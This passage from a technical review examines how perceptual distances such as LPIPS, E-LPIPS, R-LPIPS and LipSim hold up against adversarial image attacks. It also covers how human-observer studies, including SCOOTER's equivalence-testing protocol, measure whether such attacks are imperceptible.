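The winning team, AdvRandom, chose a separate budget for each image. The team built each attack on one group of networks and checked it on another, raising the budget in steps until the second group gave the true class a probability below 1% (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*). GoodAdv changed each image's Fourier coefficients, mainly those for fine detail, to which human eyes are less sensitive. DemiguiseWoo included LPIPS and the squared pixel error in its attack's loss.

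People decided the final ranking because the aim was to fool a classifier without changing what a person sees, and none of the three terms measures that. In the last stage, the organisers ran each finalist's program on 5,000 new photographs, and five people compared each successful image with its original. If most of them thought the meaning had changed, the image scored 0. Otherwise, it scored its average quality rating (out of five) divided by five.

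| Team | Limit on the change | Machine score, stage two | FID and LPIPS terms multiplied | Human score, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | $L_\infty$, chosen per image | 74.93 | 0.91 | 2210 |
| GoodAdv | Mostly fine detail | 57.32 | 0.75 | 2114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | LPIPS and squared error in the loss | 63.31 | 0.83 | 1861 |
| Advers | $L_\infty$, $32/255$ | 66.27 | 0.83 | 1816 |
| fangzheng00 | $L_\infty$, $16/255$ | 56.37 | 0.70 | 1805 |

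The fourth column is the machine score divided by the success rate. The two rankings agree on first, third and fifth place, but GoodAdv rose from fourth to second and Advers fell from second to fourth. Chen, Mao and colleagues attribute GoodAdv's rise to the visual quality of its images, but it had ranked below three of the other four teams on FID and LPIPS combined.

The fall of Advers is easier to explain. In the final stage it fooled the classifiers on 95.48% of the images, but its average quality works out to only 1.9 out of five if images that changed meaning count as 0, compared with 2.3 for fangzheng00. The automatic measures had ranked Advers above fangzheng00. Even the winner, AdvRandom, averaged only 2.85, so its images also looked noticeably modified.

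Five teams are too few to measure how well the rankings agree, and these are the five that people scored highest. The photographs also changed between stages, and teams may have changed their settings. The result is still a reason not to treat a product of FID and LPIPS as a substitute for human judgement when teams are competing to raise it.

### Averaging over random transformations

Kettunen and colleagues' repair, E-LPIPS, makes an attack work on many versions of an image at once. It applies the same random transformation $T$ to both images and averages the resulting distances:

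$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_T\big[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x), T(y))\big] .$$

The transformations shift, flip and shrink the images, swap their colour channels and dim each channel by a random amount. E-LPIPS also compares the images' pixels and their features at every convolutional layer, replaces one step of the network with a smoother one, and switches off a random 1% of the network's units.

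Both attacks became much weaker, even when the attacker knew all this and averaged gradients over the transformations. The images that were close to the original under this distance were 3.0 times as far from it in $L_2$ as the noisy copy, compared with 16.2 times for LPIPS. Small changes could raise the distance to only 0.63 times that between different photographs, compared with 3.12 times for LPIPS.

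Comparing the pixels directly explains little of the improvement, even though Kettunen and colleagues measured the first attack's success in $L_2$. In a separate run, the pixel comparison, the extra layers and the smoother step together reduced that success only from 16.3 to 14.5 times. The geometric transformations brought it to 10.8, the colour changes to 6.3, the changes of size to 4.6 and the random switching to 3.0.

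Without an attack, E-LPIPS matched human judgments on BAPPS 69.2% of the time, compared with 68.7% for LPIPS with VGG and 70.1% for LPIPS with SqueezeNet. Kettunen and colleagues did not report its agreement under attack. Its main drawback is speed, since they recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations for a precise distance.

Random transformations had earlier failed to protect classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that distances are easier to protect because an attacker must change features throughout the network to fool a distance, but only the output to fool a classifier. That may explain why overestimates are harder to produce. It explains underestimates less well, because the attacker then wants the features to stay the same.

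### Adversarial training and the problem of scale

*R-LPIPS* applies adversarial training to LPIPS. At every step of fitting the distance to the human judgments in BAPPS, it attacks one of the two distorted patches, so the distance learns to rank them correctly despite the adversarial noise.

In the paper's own test, R-LPIPS was only modestly more robust than LPIPS. On patches with flaws produced by small image-repair networks, an $L_\infty$ attack of $8/255$ on one patch lowered LPIPS's score from 83.5% to 70.0% and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to 75.2%. Both scores stayed well above 50%, so the attack failed to reverse most rankings. Croce and colleagues used half that budget but attacked the reference image for 100 steps, and agreement fell to 7.0% on BAPPS. The tests differ, but the gap suggests the original test was too weak.

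*R-LPIPS* also repeated the inflation attack against the new distance, and the values stayed far below 0.5. Nothing in the training puts the two distances on the same scale, so these low values are not good evidence on their own. A useless distance that is 0 for every pair of images would also resist inflation. Resistance to overestimates therefore means little without a check that visible changes still receive large values.

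The same question affects the paper's next experiment, which gave Perceptual PGD and the Lagrangian attack a budget of 0.5 in R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS. The accuracy of PAT-AlexNet on CIFAR-10 fell from 26.6% to 4.3% under Perceptual PGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under the Lagrangian attack. *R-LPIPS* presents these as stronger attacks. But if R-LPIPS gives smaller values than LPIPS for the same change, the new budget allows larger changes. The paper calls the changes in its example images invisible, but comparing the attacks at equal visibility would need human ratings.

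### Limiting the slope

*LipSim* (2023) offers a guarantee. It uses a network with a Lipschitz bound of 1, so changing one image by $\delta$ can change its distance to any other image by at most the length of $\delta$:

$$|d(x_1,x_2) - d(x_1+\delta,x_2)| \le \|\delta\|_2 .$$

The developers first train the network to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings and then tune it on NIGHTS. If two images are 0.8 apart, a change of length 0.1 leaves the distance between 0.7 and 0.9. The bound therefore limits how much invisible noise can inflate a distance or make different pictures appear similar to the network.

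The bound limits how fast the distance can rise but does not require it to rise at all, so the distance could still underestimate large visible changes. For example, a distance of 0 for every pair of images would satisfy the bound.

The guarantee is also useful only for small changes. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by $4/255$ gives a $\delta$ of length 6.1. LipSim compares embeddings by cosine distance, which never exceeds 2, so the bound rules nothing out for a change of that size. Whether LipSim resists such changes has to be tested.

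### Starting from a robust encoder

Croce and colleagues adversarially trained their CLIP encoders in two ways. TeCoA trains the encoder to match each attacked photograph with a caption naming its class. FARE needs no labels. It keeps the embedding of the attacked photograph close to the one that the original encoder $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ gave the clean photograph, by minimising

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2 .$$

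FARE also works for DINO, which has no text encoder. The table shows agreement with human judgments under the same $4/255$ attack on the reference image.

| Distance | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, attack | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
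| DINO with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| CLIP with TeCoA, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

The robust encoders do far better, and their results have been checked more thoroughly than those for R-LPIPS. Running the attack for longer barely lowered their scores, and an attack that uses no gradients was no more effective. But on BAPPS, even the best encoder in the table gives the wrong answer most of the time under attack. One likely reason is that BAPPS includes close calls on which people disagreed, so a smaller change to an image can reverse which one the encoder ranks as closer.

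The FARE version of CLIP, the best of the robust encoders at filtering unaltered pictures, still recognised 75.0% of pornographic pictures after they were attacked, compared with 26.2% for LipSim. When Croce and colleagues repeated the grey-image experiment with this encoder, the result showed recognisable content from the photograph instead of noise. This is the most direct sign that robust training also reduces underestimates, but the evidence consists of example images and does not measure how often underestimates still occur.

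### The pixel norm returns

All the perceptual distances trained to resist attack still depend on the norms they were meant to replace. R-LPIPS is trained on $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ attacks, LipSim's guaranteed bound is in $L_2$, and the robust encoders are trained on $L_\infty$ changes of $4/255$. Croce and colleagues say that a perceptual distance should ideally withstand kinds of attack it was not trained on. They use an $L_2$ attack of length 3 as a stand-in for these, though it also adds noise pixel by pixel. Under that attack, the tuned TeCoA encoder agreed with people on 84.5% of the NIGHTS triplets.

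Small pixel noise is a reasonable test for overestimates, because people would rarely notice it. It doesn't cover other invisible changes, such as the slight bending that Ghildyal and Liu used to fool several distances at once. It also doesn't cover large visible changes designed to leave the features unchanged, which an attacker with a perceptual budget looks for. Of the repairs, only E-LPIPS has a measured result for that attack, on 30 photographs.

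## Checking the distance against human observers

Researchers can check a distance against what people see, but people's answers depend on the question. Suppose an attack repaints a red car blue. Anyone who compares the picture with the original will say the two differ. Few people who see only the blue car will say the picture was modified, because it looks like an ordinary photograph. If asked what the picture shows, they will still say a car.

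Asking observers "Are these two images the same?" tests closeness to the original, asking "Has someone modified this image?" tests realism, and asking "What does it show?" tests the label. The first question is the one needed to test a budget in LPIPS or image Wasserstein distance.

### Same or different

Laidlaw and colleagues put this question to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw an ImageNet-100 photograph and an attacked version of it in random order, for one second each, with a blank screen for 250 milliseconds between them. The study covered seven attacks at three budgets each and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. As a check, some pairs contained the same image twice, and workers called 4.1% of these different.

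The table gives the share of attacked pairs that people called different.

| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ (2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| $L_2$ | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Spatial | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual PGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian attack (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

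Laidlaw and colleagues describe the budgets in each column as similarly visible, but in the medium column the share of pairs in which people noticed the change ranges from 9% to 42%. They tested their ImageNet-100 classifiers with the medium budgets, so the joint accuracy under five attacks combines $L_\infty$ noise that people seldom noticed with recolouring that they noticed in about four pairs out of ten.

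A low share does not mean that people cannot see the change, because it also depends on how sure they want to be before answering "different". Signal detection theory separates the two. In its simplest form, each pair gives the viewer an impression of difference that varies at random, and the viewer answers "different" when the impression exceeds a personal threshold. If $H$ is the share of "different" answers for attacked pairs, $F$ the share for identical pairs, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, the visibility of the change is

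$$d' = z(H) - z(F) .$$

For Perceptual PGD at the medium budget, $H = 0.09$ and $F = 0.041$, so $d' = -1.34 + 1.74 = 0.40$. Under this model, a viewer shown one identical pair and one attacked pair, and asked which contained the change, would be right about 61% of the time. For the Lagrangian attack at the same budget, the viewer would be right 79% of the time. These are rough estimates because real viewers do not all use the same threshold, but 79% is far above the 50% expected if the change were invisible.

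The study also lets us compare attacks that are similarly visible, rather than equally distant. $L_\infty$ noise that people noticed in 11% of pairs fooled its target network 44.3% of the time, while Perceptual PGD, noticed in 9%, succeeded 68.6% of the time. The Lagrangian attack at its small budget was noticed in 14% of pairs and succeeded 76.5% of the time. Each attack targeted a network trained to resist that kind of attack, so the targets were not identical.

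Observers miss some changes because one second is too little time to inspect a whole photograph, and the blank screen removes the flicker that would otherwise draw the eye to them. Someone who could switch between the two images for a minute would find more differences. The test suits an attacker whose victims scroll past a picture, but it is too lenient for an artist who compares a cloaked painting with the original.

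### What a correlation of 0.94 covers

To check LPIPS against these answers, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the average LPIPS distance of the pairs from each attack and compared it with the share of those pairs that people called different. With AlexNet features, the correlation was 0.94.

This correlation is between averages for each attack, so it can hold even if distance and noticing don't rise together for individual images. Suppose one attack produces an image at distance 0.1 that 20% of people notice and another at 0.3 that nobody notices. A stronger attack produces one at 0.5 that 60% notice and another at 0.7 that 40% notice. From the first attack to the second, the average distance rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the average share of people who notice rises from 10% to 50%. But within each attack, people notice the image at the larger distance less often.

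Part of the correlation is also easy to obtain, because raising an attack's budget increases both the distance and the chance that people notice the change. Any sensible distance will therefore correlate somewhat with human judgments across three budgets. Ranking different kinds of attack correctly is a harder test. The result supports using LPIPS to choose comparable average budgets across attacks, but it gives little assurance about an individual image that an attacker found by searching for changes that LPIPS underestimates.

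In a 2019 behavioural study, Ayon Sen and colleagues tested whether pixel norms predict which image changes people notice. If a norm did, changes that people only just notice would all have about the same size under it. They found that no $L_p$ norm fitted human perception, and neither did the earth mover's distance, SSIM or a distance between the embeddings of a deep network.

### Asking whether someone modified the image

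*SCOOTER* has raters judge one image at a time, so they never need to see the original. Its protocol is the most complete for adversarial images, and much of it deals with careless or unsuitable raters.

1. Recruit people through Prolific, an online service for research studies, and accept only those who report fluent English and normal colour vision.
2. Test their colour vision with five images, one of which contains no digit. Anyone who gets one wrong leaves the study.
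3. Explain the task and show six pairs, each with one edited image. Participants must identify at least five. The researchers edited these images by hand in a photo editor, so that nobody learns the traces of a particular attack.
4. Show 50 unaltered photographs and 50 attacked images in random order. Participants rate each from $-2$ (definitely modified) to $+2$ (definitely real).
5. Mix in six attention checks. Three are badly damaged photographs, and three contain a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Anyone who fails two is excluded from the results.

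In the first experiment, 128 people accepted the invitation and 74 gave usable ratings. Seventeen failed the colour test, although all had reported normal colour vision. Many of the failures across the experiments came from people who reported seeing a digit in the test image that had none, which suggests carelessness more than colour blindness.

The exact strictness of the screening seems to matter little. Admitting seven people who had identified only four of the six edited images changed one attack's average rating from $-1.67$ to $-1.65$. Stricter attention filters changed the averages by at most about 0.04.

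### Showing that there is no difference

If an attack is imperceptible, its images should get about the same ratings as unaltered photographs. The usual statistical test cannot establish this because it only measures evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. In a small, noisy study, that evidence will often be weak even when the difference is large.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter, and the test then assumes that the true difference exceeds it:

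$$H_0:\; |\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{mod}}| > 0.2, \qquad H_A:\; |\mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{mod}}| \le 0.2 .$$

Here $\mu_{\text{real}}$ and $\mu_{\text{mod}}$ are the average ratings of unaltered and attacked images, and 0.2 is the margin in *SCOOTER*. Two one-sided tests must both succeed, one ruling out a difference above $0.2$ and the other a difference below $-0.2$. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-0.2$ and $0.2$.

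Three invented studies show how the two approaches can disagree:

| Measured difference | Standard error | Ordinary test | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | No significant difference | $-0.16$ to $1.16$ | Not shown |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No significant difference | $-0.03$ to $0.13$ | Yes |
| 0.12 | 0.03 | Significant difference | $0.07$ to $0.17$ | Yes |

A researcher using the ordinary test would call the attack in the top row imperceptible, even though it has the largest measured difference and the weakest data.

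Ratings by the same person resemble each other, as do ratings of the same photograph, and the standard error has to account for both. *SCOOTER* therefore fits a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between people and between images separately from the effect of the attack.

To choose the margin, its developers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and calculated how much the average rating of unaltered photographs varied from group to group. In the most variable experiment, the average for all participants was 0.92, and the group averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11. A margin of 0.2 on either side of 0.92 just covers this range.

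The margin thus reflects how much groups of raters differ, and the smallest change people notice may be smaller or larger than it. Suppose one attacked image in twenty looks definitely modified when it would otherwise have looked definitely real. Each such image scores four points lower, which lowers the average by 0.2. An attack could therefore pass even if 5% of its images look definitely modified.

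### How the six attacks fared

The 346 participants rated attacks that recolour images (SemAdv, cAdv and NCF) or rework them with a diffusion model (AdvPP, ACA and DiffAttack). The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 classifier trained to withstand $L_\infty$ changes of $4/255$. The last column gives the share of attacked images that the language model GPT-4o rated as modified.

| Attack | Classifier fooled | Unaltered photographs | Attacked images | Gap | GPT-4o flagged |
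|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | $-0.52$ | 1.11 | 29% |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | $-1.16$ | 1.87 | 61% |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | $-1.06$ | 1.98 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | $-1.39$ | 2.39 | 89% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | $-1.67$ | 2.59 | 90% |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | $-1.69$ | 2.72 | 95% |

The smallest gap is more than five times the margin. Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove a difference, but the test for differences above 0.2 gave a p-value of 1.000 for every attack, so a test in the opposite direction would have found a gap larger than the margin.

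More advanced methods did not always produce better-looking images. SemAdv, which only shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack.

The ratings of unaltered photographs also changed with the attack. They were around 0.9 to 1.0 in four experiments but fell to 0.59 in the experiment with AdvPP and 0.72 in the one with ACA. Participants in those two experiments took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. People who cannot easily tell which images are altered apparently begin to doubt the real ones too. The difference between the ratings of unaltered and attacked images is therefore a better basis for comparing attacks than the rating of the attacked images alone.

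*SCOOTER* concludes that an attack's success against the classifier does not correlate with how well it escapes notice. In its own figures, however, the more successful attacks tended to be easier to spot. The rank correlation between success and gap is 0.71, though six attacks are too few to establish whether the two are related.

A seventh study tested a variant of the attack that won the 2021 competition on unrestricted attacks. The gap was 1.01, the smallest of all, but the attack fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of photographs. It also failed the equivalence test.

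The robust target probably made all these attacks more visible, because small changes would not have fooled it. The examples in the NCF and cAdv papers show milder colours. The results also concern only realism. Nobody asked the participants to name the object, so they could have taken an image as unmodified and still not have given it its original label.

### Automatic measures in place of raters

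A full study costs about £215 per attack, so an automatic substitute is attractive. *SCOOTER* compared its human ratings with 15 full-reference measures, including LPIPS, PieAPP, SSIM and PSNR. For each attack, it ranked the images by each measure and by their average human rating.

TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, agreed best with people on four of the six attacks. Its rank correlation was 0.46 for SemAdv and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but between $-0.06$ and 0.14 for the others. PieAPP did best on cAdv, with a correlation of 0.17, and PSNR did best on NCF, with 0.15. LPIPS was not the best measure for any attack.

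These values are far below the 0.94 that Laidlaw and colleagues found for per-attack averages. Besides the averaging, the studies differ in what the raters saw. All 15 measures use the original image, which the raters in *SCOOTER* did not see, so the blue car would correctly get both a large distance and a good rating.

Noise in the ratings also limits the correlation. For NCF, 61 people gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 different images, fewer than two per image, so even a perfect measure could not match the averages closely. But noise cannot fully explain the low correlations, because AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each and the best measure still reached a correlation of only 0.10.

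Measures that compare whole collections of images seemed to do even worse. The Fréchet distance, which FID also uses, placed the most visible attack, NCF, closest to real photographs (147) and the least visible, AdvPP, farthest away (1,865). *SCOOTER* treats this as a warning about the measure.

Sample size is another possible explanation. The Fréchet distance tends to be larger for small samples, and the success rates imply about 2,700 successful images for NCF but only 241 for AdvPP. The two attacks with the fewest images had the largest distances. A fair comparison would use the same number of images from each attack.

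GPT-4o received the same instructions as the participants and rated all 2,966 photographs separately for under $5. It rated 96% of unaltered photographs as real and flagged about nine in ten images from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack. But it gave AdvPP's images an average rating of $+0.50$, on the "real" side of the scale, whereas people gave them an average of $-0.52$.

Researchers can therefore use GPT-4o to reject an attack but not to approve one. If it flags most of the images, people will probably notice the changes too, and the researcher can save the cost of a human study. Otherwise, the study is still needed. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but each would need its own comparison with human ratings.

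### Asking what the image shows

Sharif and colleagues compared the labels that different people gave. A more recent study shows how to judge whether a model's labels are as good as another person's. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two adversarially trained classifiers disagree. They searched the inputs of an image generator for an image $x$ that minimises

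$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x) ,$$

which is low when one classifier is confident of class $A$ and the other of class $B$. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judgements per image.

Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made with it. The majority vote of the other participants predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers compared in each choice agrees with the person. The experiment does show that people mostly agreed with each other and that none of the four classifiers consistently matched their choices.

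The results for 17 other robust classifiers are easier to interpret because these classifiers had no part in making the images. On average, they agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robustness to pixel noise therefore doesn't guarantee human-like categories, and anyone who builds a distance on a robust classifier's features still has to check whether it keeps different classes apart.

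People's labels are not completely stable either. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people photographs for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes when the photographs had been altered to fool many networks at once. Short viewing therefore makes people more likely to misread the object, as well as hiding changes from people who are looking for them.

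In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues tested people without the time limit. They showed two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. People chose the version altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 out of 255. The effect was small, and it did not make anyone see a cat. But it means that a change too faint to notice can still affect people's judgements.

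Most tests with human observers have used the usual kind of attack, in which a small change alters the model's answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which a very large change leaves the model's answer the same. It notes that nobody has yet measured how people's answers vary with the size of the change in this setting. A curve of this relationship, called a psychometric function, would show how large a change must be before people stop recognising an object that the model still names.

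### What recent attack papers report

Many attack papers now include a small user study, but the designs differ so much that the percentages are hard to compare. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports two on its own attack, M-Attack-V2. In one, people saw 50 images, half of them perturbed, and labelled each as perturbed or clean. They flagged 42% of the perturbed images at a budget of $16/255$ and 27.4% at $8/255$.

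The paper counts the 58% of adversarial images that people did not flag at the larger budget as passing the human check. The meaning of that figure depends on how often people also flagged clean images. If they had flagged 42% of those too, they would have been doing no better than guessing. At the smaller budget, people flagged only 27.4% of adversarial images and made more mistakes on clean ones, so the change was harder to identify than the drop to 27.4% alone suggests.

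In the other study, which put the same attack's rate at about 30%, each participant saw ten images from each of four attacks and had to pick the 20 most perturbed, wrongly believing that half of the 40 were clean. Because everyone had to pick 20, the four rates had to average 50%, and any attack would be picked less often when shown with cruder ones. This design can rank attacks, but it can't show that any of them is hard to see.

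*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) measured the severity of artefacts instead. Participants used the same 27-inch screen in the same room, saw each image for two seconds and scored its artefacts from 1 to 5. Sharing a screen removes a source of variation that online studies can't control. But an artefact score measures how bad an image looks, and people may give a good score to an image they know has been altered.

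Other papers report only learned distances. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* studies attacks that limit the sum of all changes but tend to change a few values a lot, and adds a cap on the change to any single value. On ImageNet photographs, a cap of $4/255$ lowered one attack's success rate from 89.4% to 85.5%, the median LPIPS distance from 0.0155 to 0.0049, and the median DISTS distance from 0.0194 to 0.0074.

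The paper is right not to treat this fall as proof that the changes are harder to see. Both LPIPS values are far below 0.05, the level Glaze uses for changes artists sometimes notice, though the versions of LPIPS may differ. A fall of two thirds could make a visible change invisible or make no difference to what people see.

LPIPS may also be the wrong measure for this comparison. In the paper's comparison of capped and uncapped attacks with the same total change, the cap reduced the median largest change from about 117 levels out of 255 to 4. A few bright specks could be easy to see yet add little to LPIPS, which averages over the whole picture. The cap may therefore help more than the distances indicate. A same-or-different test with human observers, using photographs on which both versions of the attack succeed, would settle whether it does.

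### Running a study

A researcher who wants to claim that changes within some budget are imperceptible could proceed as follows.

1. Pick the question that fits the claim. For a distance from an original, show both images and ask whether they are the same. For an attack without a fixed original, ask whether someone has modified the image. In both cases, ask a separate group to name the object.
2. Add controls. Include identical pairs or unaltered photographs from the same source, and use the strongest available attack at several budgets.
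3. Set the margin before collecting any answers. It could be 0.2 on the five-point scale, or five percentage points above the rate at which people call identical pairs different.
4. Calculate the sample size from the margin. If people call a share $p$ of identical pairs different, the number of answers needed for attacked pairs, and again for identical ones, is about
$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(1.645 + 1.28)^2}{m^2} .$$
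This gives an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within the margin $m$ when there is truly no difference. With $p = 0.041$, a margin of five points needs about 270 answers of each kind, and a margin of one point about 6,700. The formula assumes independent answers. If five people judge each pair and their answers have a correlation of 0.3, the numbers rise by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$. For the five-point scale, *SCOOTER* recommends 50 participants with 100 ratings each.
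5. To test the distance as well as the attack, collect at least ten answers per image and compare distance with visibility image by image, separately for each attack.
6. Report the exact question, the viewing time, how many people took part and why any were excluded. Give the result for the controls next to the result for the attack, with a confidence interval for the difference. State the attack's success rate and its target too, since an attack that changes almost nothing passes any test of visibility.
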